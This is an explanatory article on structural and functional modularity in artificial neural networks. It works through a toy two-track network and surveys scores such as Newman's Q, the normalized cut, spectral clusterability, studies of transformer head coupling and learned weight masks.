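# Structural and functional measures of modularity in artificial neural networks

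## What does it mean to call a neural network modular?

An artificial neural network is modular if it divides into parts that work somewhat independently of one another. However, Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed the term across several sciences in *Modularity in Deep Learning* and found no universally agreed definition. All the fields use it to mean that a whole breaks down into smaller units, but they differ on whether the units must also be autonomous, specialized, reusable or replaceable.

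A trained neural network can be modular in two main senses. It is structurally modular if its units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them, and functionally modular if different groups do different jobs. A network can have one property without the other, and researchers have devised scores for both.

### Neurons, weights and the graph

A neural network is a large formula built from simple units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds one more number, its bias. It passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation, which other neurons take as input. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. Neurons usually form layers. An input layer holds the data, one or more hidden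 layers process it, and an output layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as an example. The two-track network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each between 0 and 1, and two outputs:

y1 = |x1 − x2|
y2 = |x3 − x4|

Four hidden neurons do the work. Two of them serve y1:

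h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y1 = h1 + h2

The other two, h3 and h4, compute y2 from x3 and x4 in the same way. Every bias is zero and every weight is +1 or −1. If x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0.2, then h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0 because its total is negative, and y1 is 0.5. If the two inputs are swapped, h1 is 0 and h2 is 0.5, so y1 is computed from h2 instead.

To study a network's wiring, researchers draw it as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. Signals in most networks run one way, from input to output, but Amer and Maul (2019) note in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that most work in this area ignores direction to keep the mathematics manageable. The graph of the two-track network has ten nodes: four inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Connecting every neuron to every neuron in the next layer would take 24 edges. This network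 has only 12, each of strength 1, and they form two separate pieces. One piece connects x1 and x2 to h1 and h2, which connect to y1. The other connects x3 and x4 to h3 and h4, which connect to y2. All 12 missing edges would have joined the two pieces.

A graph whose edges record only the size of each weight shows where signals can go and how strong the links are, but not what the network computes. If every −1 in this network were changed to +1, the graph would stay the same, but y1 would become 2(x1 + x2), which doesn't involve a difference.

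### Structure and function

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) define structural modularity as the degree to which a network divides into distinct groups with much denser connections inside than between them. They define functional modularity as the degree to which candidate modules perform specialized and distinct functions. These modules may or may not match the densely connected groups. In either sense, a module is a group of the network's parts proposed as a unit, and a partition is a division of all the parts into non-overlapping groups.

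On the functional side they adapt four conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules:

- a module carries out only part of a larger function
- it responds only to particular kinds of input
- damage to it leaves the working of other modules intact
- it has restricted access to information outside itself.

In the two-track network, the structural modules are also the functional modules. No connection crosses between the tracks, so the network is as structurally modular as a network with two groups can be. Each track computes one of the two differences, reacts only to its own pair of inputs and has no access to the other pair. The network also meets the condition about damage. Forcing h1 and h2 to zero makes y1 equal 0 for every input but leaves y2 correct, while forcing h3 and h4 to zero makes y2 equal 0 and leaves y1 correct. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation,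 and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as their field's gold standard for establishing modularity.

The wiring alone is enough to show that the tracks are separate modules here only because no connections cross between them, so neither can affect the other's output, whatever its weights are. If a few connections did cross, whether the tracks counted as separate modules would depend on what those connections carried.

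A network could have structurally distinct modules without each one specializing in a different function. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and sparse ones between them. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). For this task, each half needs only one bit from the other, indicating whether its digit is odd or even. But if even 1% of the possible links between the halves exist, there are 100 in each direction, and nothing in the training restricts them to carrying parity. Each half could end up working on both digits, while the graph would still show two dense clusters with few links between them. In the trained networks, the halves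 specialized strongly only when the links between them were extremely sparse.

*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that modular structure carries over into function only if the paths signals take through the network over several steps respect the module boundaries. Counting the links between modules does not test this, because a few heavily used links can carry a lot of signal.

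A network could also have separate functions without having separate groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues point out that two independent computations might each be spread across every neuron in a layer, so that no grouping of neurons would separate them but a change of coordinates would.

### Lipson's definition

Hod Lipson's *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, a workshop paper that became a journal article in 2007, defines functional modularity as "the structural localization of function". On this view, a part is modular to the extent that its effect on the system does not depend on the other parts. Lipson gives the example of a car, in which a mechanic can replace the carburettor with a newer type without changing the rest of the engine.

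To apply this definition, we express the system's function as a number and measure how strongly that number depends on the elements in a chunk of the system. The more this dependence changes when something outside the chunk changes, the less modular the chunk is.

A first derivative measures how the function depends on one element, and a second derivative measures how that dependence changes as a second element varies. Lipson suggested collecting the second derivatives for all pairs of elements in a table, the Hessian matrix. Modules then appear as blocks of large entries, with small entries elsewhere.

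Lipson had in mind the parameters of an evolving system. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, carried the idea over to trained networks by using the activations of hidden neurons as the elements and the loss as the function. For the two-track network the calculation is short. Let the loss be the squared error, (y1 − t1)² + (y2 − t2)², where t1 and t2 are the correct answers. Neurons h1 and h2 both feed y1, so the second derivative for that pair is 2. Neurons h1 and h3 feed different outputs, so theirs is 0. The whole table is:

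| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two blocks are the two tracks.

This result depends on the choice of function, so a claim of functional modularity is incomplete unless it names the function. If only the product of the two outputs matters, the loss becomes (y1·y2 − t)². Where the network answers correctly, the entry for h1 and h3 is now 2·y1·y2, which is above zero whenever both outputs are. Raising h1 changes the product a lot if y2 is large and hardly at all if y2 is near zero, so the effect of one track depends on the state of the other. The weights have not changed, but the network is no longer fully modular by Lipson's test.

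Lipson also separated modularity from repetition. A car's engine and carburettor are both modules, although the car has only one of each. The distinction matters for neural networks because engineers often call an architecture modular when it stacks many copies of a few standard blocks. Béna and Goodman agree that recent deep learning models are modular in that sense, but say it is unclear whether they are functionally modular in the way people think the brain is.

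### Why researchers wanted a score

Much of the early demand for a numerical measure of modularity came from biology. Networks of genes, proteins and neurons tend to contain dense clusters with sparse links between them, and biologists disagreed about why evolution would produce this structure. A modular network seems easier to adapt, since a change to one part leaves the rest intact, but that advantage appears only in the long run, and selection for it may be too weak to explain the modularity found in nature. Modularity is hard to watch evolving in living things, so researchers evolved small networks on computers. They copied the best performers with random mutations, generation after generation, and checked whether modules appeared.

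Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that evolved networks became modular if the task kept changing while its sub-problems stayed the same. Under a fixed task, evolution produced non-modular networks. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested whether modularity is instead a by-product of pressure to use fewer connections. Their networks had eight inputs, representing the pixels of a tiny retina, and had to determine whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right half. The task splits naturally into judging each half and then combining the two answers.

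Clune and colleagues measured modularity with the Q score, which reflects how many more connections fall within groups than would be expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.18 for networks evolved for performance alone and 0.42 for those evolved for both performance and less wiring. Performance could not have replaced Q as a measure of modularity, because when the researchers searched for the best network at each combination of Q and amount of wiring, they found perfect solutions across the whole range, including both modular and non-modular networks.

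They tested function separately rather than inferring it from Q. They split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and checked whether the left and right inputs landed in different groups. They did in 56% of the runs with a wiring cost and in none of the runs without one. They also looked for pairs of neurons whose outputs perfectly solved the left and right sub-problems, and found them in 39% of the runs with a wiring cost and in none of the others. Another of their experiments shows why such checks are needed. It used a task that does not split because it requires information from all eight pixels, and the wiring cost still raised Q, though to a lower level than on the task that splits.

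Other biologists had already studied more than wiring. In *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2008) evolved artificial metabolic networks and examined their connections, the information in them and how the effects of genes combine.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, want a measure for a more practical reason. A large network has too many weights for anyone to understand at once. If it consists of modules, a researcher could study them one at a time, just as one can understand y1 in the two-track network without looking at h3. Saha and colleagues add that a researcher might also intervene on one computation without affecting others. Both require functional modularity, so wiring helps only if it is a good guide to function. Lange and colleagues suspect that strict structural boundaries can even be counterproductive,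 because separate tasks often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene.

### Five families of measure

A formula by itself does not determine which kind of modularity a score captures. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) applies the Q score twice to the same networks, once to the connection weights, for structural modularity, and once to the correlations between neurons' activity, for functional modularity. What goes into a measure therefore matters as much as the arithmetic. The main families are these:

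- Graph scores on weights, chiefly Q, compare the share of connection weight that lies inside the groups of a partition with the share that chance would put there.
- Spectral clusterability measures how cleanly the graph can split, by using the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights (the graph Laplacian, which *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also uses to count modules) to find groups that little connection weight leaves.
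- Learned weight masks keep a trained network's weights frozen and switch each one on or off, so as to find the weights that a chosen sub-task needs.
- Ablation silences part of a network and records what the network can no longer do.
- Information measures estimate how many bits the activity of one group reveals about another group, or about a particular input or output.

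## How is modularity scored from the weights alone?

Researchers mainly use two scores for structural modularity, Q and the normalized cut (n-cut). The n-cut adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group. Both scores use the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge, so neither depends on the data or on the network's activity.

### The Q score

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced Q in 2004 to find communities in networks of any kind. For a graph with weighted edges the formula is:

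Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j. The terms are:

- Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, or zero if there is none.
- kᵢ is the degree of neuron i, the total strength of its edges.
- m is the total strength of all the edges in the graph. The degrees add up to 2m because every edge has two ends.
- δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 if they are not, so only pairs within a group count.

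The term kᵢkⱼ/2m comes from the null model, a random network that Q compares with the real one. This network is made by cutting every edge of the real one in half and joining the loose ends at random. Neuron i has kᵢ ends, and each joins neuron j with probability of about kⱼ/2m, so the expected strength between the two is kᵢkⱼ/2m. Every neuron keeps its degree, so a group does not score well just because its neurons have many connections. Amer and Maul explain that without subtracting this term, the best partition would always be a single group containing the whole network.

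Q is easier to calculate group by group. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) rewrites it as a sum over groups, where each term measures how many more edges the group contains than the null model predicts. Each term is the share of all edge weight that lies inside the group, minus the square of the group's share of all edge ends.

The two-track network has 12 edges of strength 1, and so 24 edge ends. Each track contains 6 edges and 12 ends, so it contributes 6/12 − (12/24)² = 1/4, and the two tracks together give Q = 1/2. If we added another connection of strength 1, from x1 to h3, the tracks would contain 12 of the 13 edges and Q would fall to 12/13 − 1/2, or about 0.42.

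A partition into two groups can't have a Q above 1/2. With k groups of equal weight and no edges between them, Q is 1 − 1/k, so ten perfectly separate groups would score 0.9. A higher Q can therefore mean that a network has more groups rather than better-separated ones.

### Searching for the best partition

Every partition has its own Q, and researchers usually report the highest value they can find. Even the ten neurons of the two-track network can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. Amer and Maul note that finding the partition with the highest Q is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

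Most searches look for a good partition rather than the best one. The Louvain algorithm, a common choice, starts with every neuron in its own group and moves neurons one at a time into a neighbour's group whenever the move raises Q. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, but the resulting partition can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, ran the algorithm 100 times with different random seeds and kept the partition with the highest Q.

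### Why the null model fits layered networks badly

The null model lets any edge end join any other. *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks* (2012) describes it as particularly useful where any two nodes could in theory connect. This assumption is reasonable for friendships, but in a standard layered network a neuron can connect only to neurons in adjacent layers. In the two-track network, the null model assigns x1 and x2 an expected connection strength of 2 × 2/24, or 0.17, although they cannot connect. Half of the weight it predicts inside each track falls on such impossible pairs.

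The error does not affect the score here, because a null model that randomized the connections between each pair of layers separately would also put half of the weight inside the tracks. It matters more in deeper networks. Suppose a network has six layers of equal width, and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1. Nothing about its wiring suggests modules. If the network is split into the first three layers and the last three, four of the five sets of connections lie inside the two groups. The groups therefore hold 80% of the weight, while the null model predicts 50%, which gives a Q of 0.30 that comes entirely from the layering.

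*Null Models and Community Detection in Multi-Layer Networks* (2016) gives the general rule that a null model should capture every source of systematic variation in the network except the communities. Layering is one such source, but the usual null model leaves it out. Lange and colleagues also doubted that neural networks are suited to a null model from random graph theory, which usually deals with whether two nodes connect at all.

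Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) ran into this problem in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train small networks to move around simple grid worlds. A penalty on long connections during training pushed the networks towards visibly separate modules, one for each axis of movement, but the standard Louvain algorithm split these modules into pieces that spanned too few layers. It also made errors at the input layer, where a single input may feed many neurons. In a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules used the identity of the target key, and the algorithm failed to tell the modules apart in the first layer.

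To address this, they left the inputs out of the first search, then attached each input to the group it was most strongly connected to, and finally merged neighbouring groups step by step. Each merge had to increase the sum of isolation and agreement. Isolation is the average share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. Agreement is how closely the partition matches a second one, which they obtained by running the same search on correlations between the neurons' activations. On average, the merging stage raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7%. But because agreement depends on activations, the result no longer measures structure alone.

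Another option is to change the null model. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (2007) adapts Q to graphs whose edges run only between two types of node, as in any two adjacent layers. A deep network is a chain of such graphs, so one would still have to join the groups from layer to layer.

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, also worked layer by layer and found further weaknesses in Q. They trained networks on functions with known sub-functions, removed as many neurons and connections as they could without losing accuracy, and tried to recover the sub-functions from the remaining wiring. Within a layer, they treated two neurons as close if they fed the same neurons in later layers. They then applied Q's formula to the distances between neurons instead of the connection strengths. Neurons in a good group are close together, so in this version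 a lower score is better, and a negative score is better than chance.

The score picked the right number of groups when that number was between the extremes, but it failed at both ends. With all the neurons in one group, it is always 0, however close together they are. With every neuron in its own group, it can never be positive, because the distances inside the groups are zero and only the subtracted term remains. Even a random and slightly sparse graph can therefore appear to consist entirely of separate neurons. In one network, four input neurons clearly belonged together, yet the score was lowest when each was in its own group. In a densely connected network, it was 0 for every number of groups. Patil and colleagues therefore added a separate test for these cases, which checks whether two neurons, or two groups, share fewer targets than expected by chance.

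Ordinary Q has the same limitation. When the whole network is treated as a single group, Q is always 1 − 1² = 0, whether the network is tightly integrated or has no pattern at all.

### The normalized cut

The n-cut has no built-in null model. For a partition into groups X₁ to Xₖ, it is:

n-cut = Σ (weight of edges leaving Xᵢ) / (sum of the degrees in Xᵢ)

In the two-track network no edge leaves either track, so the n-cut is 0/12 + 0/12 = 0. With the extra connection from x1 to h3, each track would have 13 edge ends, one of which would belong to the crossing edge. The n-cut would then be 1/13 + 1/13, or about 0.15.

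The n-cut divided by k, the number of groups, is a probability. If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its edge ends at random, with stronger edges more likely to be picked, it is the chance that the edge leads out of the group. In the example with the extra connection, this chance is 1/13, or about 8%.

Here are both scores for four partitions of the original two-track network:

| Partition | Number of groups | Q | n-cut |
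|---|---|---|---|
| The two tracks | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The whole network as one group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The three layers | 3 | −0.39 | 3 |
| Every neuron alone | 10 | −0.10 | 10 |

A single group always has an n-cut of 0, since no edges leave it. Researchers therefore cannot use the n-cut to choose the number of groups, k, and have to fix it beforehand.

### Spectral clustering step by step

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is also too hard to do exactly in a large network. Spectral clustering replaces it with an easier problem in linear algebra. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied it to trained networks as follows:

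1. Turn the network into a graph. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of the weight as its strength. Biases play no part, and neurons with no remaining connections drop out.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A). A is the table of edge strengths and D is a table with the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each neuron, that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
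4. Use the k numbers belonging to each neuron as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
5. Group the neurons with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes.

Given a list with one number per neuron, the Laplacian replaces each number with the difference between it and the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore has similar values for neurons joined by a strong edge, which is why the eigenvectors help with clustering. In the two-track network, one eigenvector is 1 for every neuron in the first track and 0 for every neuron in the second, and another is the reverse. The Laplacian turns both into zeros, so both have an eigenvalue of zero. With k = 2, all the neurons in the first track land on one point and all those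 in the second land on another, so k-means separates them. If a few weak edges join the tracks, the points spread out but still form clumps.

Filan and colleagues used k = 12 throughout their main experiments. They called the resulting n-cut the network's absolute clusterability, with a lower n-cut meaning a more clusterable network. Because this value depends heavily on the architecture and on the mix of large and small weights, they also measured relative clusterability. They randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, recomputed the n-cut, and repeated this 50 times. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled copies. Unlike the null model of Q, this one preserves the network's layers.

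### Clusterability in image classifiers

Filan and colleagues first tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers trained some networks normally and others with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, or with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). They measured each network before and after pruning 90% of its weights. They included pruning because Clune and colleagues had linked modularity to pressure for fewer connections.

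The networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before any training. The averages for the digit networks after training, over five runs each, were:

| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
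| Normal | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

The networks trained normally or with dropout scored lower than all of their shuffled copies, and so did the clothing networks. The gap was clearest for the pruned dropout networks, which scored 8.35 against 9.25 for their shuffled copies. Dividing these scores by 12 shows that about 70% of a typical group's connection weight left the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The groups were therefore more separate than expected by chance, but most of their connection weight still went to other groups, whereas none leaves the two tracks of the example network.

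For the L1 networks, the comparison depends heavily on the shuffled copies. Before pruning, the networks' n-cut of 9.06 was well below that of the normal networks, which makes them look more clusterable in absolute terms, but their shuffled copies scored far lower still. After pruning, the L1 networks scored 10.06 and their shuffled copies 2.72. The L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling may scatter the large ones into small fragments with almost no connection to the rest, which would give the copies a very low n-cut.

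The results for convolutional networks were weaker. These networks slide small filters over an image, and Filan and colleagues used the filters' output channels as the nodes of the graph. Small convolutional networks trained on the same two datasets were not relatively clusterable after pruning under any of the four training methods. Before pruning, only those trained with an L2 penalty were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A larger network, a version of VGG-16 trained on small colour photographs, was more clusterable than its shuffled copies only with both dropout and pruning. The gap was then wide, at 6.34 against 7.98 for the shuffled copies.

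They also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this time making 100 shuffled copies of each. All six networks had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their copies, but some of the differences were very small. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, and its copies averaged 4.185. This gap cannot be chance, because the copies varied by only about 0.001, but it means that 34.4% of a typical group's weight left the group instead of 34.9%. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91, and its copies averaged 2.94. Filan and colleagues attribute its low n-cut to the architecture, and the shuffled copies support this, since they kept the architecture and scored nearly as low.

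The result depended on k, the number of groups. Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned MLPs with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups, using ten networks for each condition and 320 shuffled copies of each network. With 4 or more groups, nearly all the networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies, but with 2 groups, none did. In that case, the digit networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 0.333, and their copies averaged 0.330. A split by depth, like the one in the six-layer example, could explain this. If one group contains the early layers and the other the late ones, shuffling weights within layers does not change the n-cut.

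To test whether the pattern of connections left by pruning could explain the clusters by itself, Filan and colleagues made copies of the networks and shuffled only the non-zero weights, which kept that pattern the same. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled networks, so pruning had left a more clusterable pattern than chance would. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the placement of the large weights among the surviving connections also contributed.

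### Does a low n-cut reflect separate functions?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they built "halves" datasets, in which each image consisted of two narrow pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In the other, the classes were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing each half separately and combining the results at the end would help. If clusters reflect independent processing, the second task should produce more of them.

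On digits, the networks that added the two classes were more clusterable after pruning than those whose halves matched. Their n-cut averaged 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies, while the networks whose halves matched averaged 8.92, compared with 9.04 for theirs. On clothing, the networks that added the classes were less clusterable in absolute terms (8.64 against 8.45), and their lead over their shuffled copies was only slightly larger than the other networks' lead over theirs. The n-cut also doesn't show whether any cluster handled the left or the right picture, which is what the hypothesis is about.

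Two further experiments gave mixed results. In one, an MLP had to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers, all sums of the same few terms, such as x²y. It could save work by computing each term once and reusing it. The pruned networks were strongly clusterable, with an n-cut of 8.01 against 9.30. In the other, networks learned from a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines. If separate regions had specialized in the two kinds of image, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead, their n-cut of 7.96 fell between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

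The strongest reason for caution comes from networks that Filan and colleagues trained on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks did no better than chance. Before pruning, they were no more clusterable than untrained networks, and after pruning, they scored the same as their shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. So the training procedure alone does not produce clusters.

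The researchers then cut the dataset to 3,000 random images, few enough for the networks to memorize. All ten networks trained without dropout learned every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, against 9.15 for the copies. The averages for real images were 8.88 against 9.18 for digits and 8.69 against 9.03 for clothing, so the networks that had memorized random images were about as clusterable as those trained on real ones. With dropout, memorization mostly failed, and only six of ten networks were more clusterable than their copies.

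Clusterability therefore seems to develop when a network learns to fit its data, whatever the data are. Random images with arbitrary labels have no shapes, halves or other features that would give groups of neurons natural sub-tasks. The groups might still divide the work, perhaps by each storing some of the images, but the n-cut does not measure this. A lower n-cut than in shuffled copies is evidence that training has organized the weights, but not that the groups have separate functions, or ones a person could identify.

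A network can also be clusterable because of how it was initialized. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, unrelated to the task, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After normal training on digits and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled copies, and were as accurate as ordinary networks. Among the other MLPs in the study, only the pruned L1 networks differed as much from their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was higher than that of the copies. Penalizing the Laplacian's small eigenvalues during training also lowered the n-cut, from 7.11 to 5.51 in small pruned networks, though accuracy fell from 93% to 90%.

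The weights can also fail to split cleanly when the task does. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a function much like that of the two-track network, with four inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. For each input and output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every path between them and added up the products. Networks with one hidden layer had significantly weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs than between related ones. Networks with two or three hidden layers did not, although they had learned the function perfectly. Positive and negative paths can cancel, so strong connections between unrelated inputs and outputs may have no effect. The deeper networks showed the separation only after pruning. Pruning both neurons and connections also revealed two completely separate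 modules in 33 of 36 networks trained to classify two digits at once.

Weights can also change without changing the network's function. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs the same but changes the graph and therefore both scores.

### Scoring transformers

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and most large language models have a different architecture, the transformer. Its main parts are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and layers of ordinary neurons. Each part reads from and adds to the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each position. No weight joins two heads directly, so researchers must decide what counts as a connection before they can build a graph of the heads.

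Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives the connections from the weights. One table of weights, W, determines the directions in which a head writes to the residual stream, and another, R, determines the directions from which a later head reads. The coupling between the two is:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars stand for the overall size of a table, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the later head reads strongly from the directions in which the earlier one writes strongly. If the directions were random, the average of C² would be 1/d, where d is the length of the residual stream. Wang found that between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this chance level, with some strongly coupled and others overlapping less than random directions would.

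Wang also groups a model's heads into communities using the weights. The usual null model of Q would suit a graph of couplings between heads better than it suits an MLP, because a head can read from any earlier layer and only heads in the same layer cannot connect. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, about 92% of pairs could connect, compared with about 24% in the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained. If all heads in different layers were equally coupled, no partition would score above zero, whereas the uniform six-layer network scored 0.30. Layering alone would therefore not raise the Q of such a graph, but random variation in the couplings could, because even random graphs can have a high Q.

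Wang describes the map as a chart of the channels that the weights permit, whether or not the model uses them on a given text. Wang had to go beyond the weights to check whether the communities were meaningful. One community contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which help it continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating that community reduced the model's ability to copy in this way by 94.7%.

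Other studies of transformers run the same kinds of algorithms on activity instead of weights. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) correlates the activations of 4,096 units over 1,000 samples, keeps each unit's 20 strongest correlations and searches the resulting graph for communities. The graph in *No Clustering, No Routing* also consists of correlations between neurons. A community in such a graph is a group of units that are active together, even if no strong connections link them.

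## What do learned weight masks show?

Graph scores are computed from a network's connections and don't show what each group of neurons does. To learn a weight mask, a researcher picks a sub-task and searches a trained network for the weights that sub-task needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed this method to find out whether ordinary networks contain functional modules. They look for weights rather than neurons because two computations can use the same neuron but different weights.

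In the two-track network, a mask for y1 would leave the six weights of the first track on and switch the other six off.

### Training a mask

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a sub-task, usually a part of the training data, such as the additions in a mixture of additions and multiplications.
3. Give every weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9.
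4. Draw an on/off choice for each weight, set the "off" weights to zero and run the network on examples of the sub-task.
5. Adjust the values of l to lower the loss plus a penalty, α Σ l. The penalty pushes every l down, so a weight tends to survive only if the sub-task needs it.
6. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The difficulty lies in step 4. Training relies on gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a tiny change in each l, but an on/off choice does not respond to tiny changes until it suddenly flips. Csordás and colleagues therefore first draw a value between 0 and 1 with a function called the Gumbel-sigmoid:

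s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

U₁ and U₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The weight is on if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). For example, a weight with l = 2.2 has a 90% chance of being on. If U₁ is 0.01 and U₂ is 0.9, s is 0.17, so the weight is off on that draw. The network runs with the rounded value, 0 or 1, but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding and uses s.

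The rounding matters because a mask with values between 0 and 1 could rescale the weights, and the masked network might then compute something the original never did.

### Specialization and reuse

Csordás and colleagues test for two properties. A network has specialization if it uses different weights for very different functions. It has reuse if it uses the same weights for the same function wherever that function occurs. If A and B are the sets of weights that two masks keep, two formulas measure their overlap:

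IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. IoMin (intersection over minimum) is the share of the smaller mask's weights that the larger mask also keeps. If one mask keeps 100 weights and the other keeps those 100 plus 280 more, IoMin is 1 but IoU is 0.26.

It is hard to know how much overlap to expect, so the researchers rely mainly on accuracy. With the mask for sub-task A, the network should perform A and fail at B. They then invert the mask, which removes the weights it kept and restores the others. If A's weights serve only A, the network should now fail at A and still perform B.

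A graph score cannot test whether a network reuses its weights. In the two-track network, both tracks compute the absolute difference between two numbers, so the network contains the same function twice, in separate weights. If each −1 in the second track became +1, the tracks would compute different functions, and their separate weights would be a sign of specialization rather than a failure of reuse. Q and the n-cut would be the same in both cases. A network that reused its weights would send both pairs of inputs through the same hidden neurons, which would join the tracks and make both scores worse.

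### Sums and products

To test for specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. To test for reuse, they trained networks on double addition, which takes four numbers and returns a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. They used MLPs and LSTMs (recurrent networks that process their input over several steps). The MLP received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both pairs.

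The unmasked networks were almost perfect at every sub-task, and each mask preserved its own sub-task while accuracy on the other fell to 3% or less. The inverted masks gave the following results, with accuracy on the first sub-task before accuracy on the second:

| Sub-tasks | Network | Without the first's weights | Without the second's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | MLP | 13%, 69% | 20%, 17% |
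| Addition, multiplication | LSTM | 2%, 6% | 1%, 2% |
| a + b, c + d | MLP | 20%, 94% | 92%, 21% |
| a + b, c + d | LSTM | 2%, 100% | 99%, 2% |

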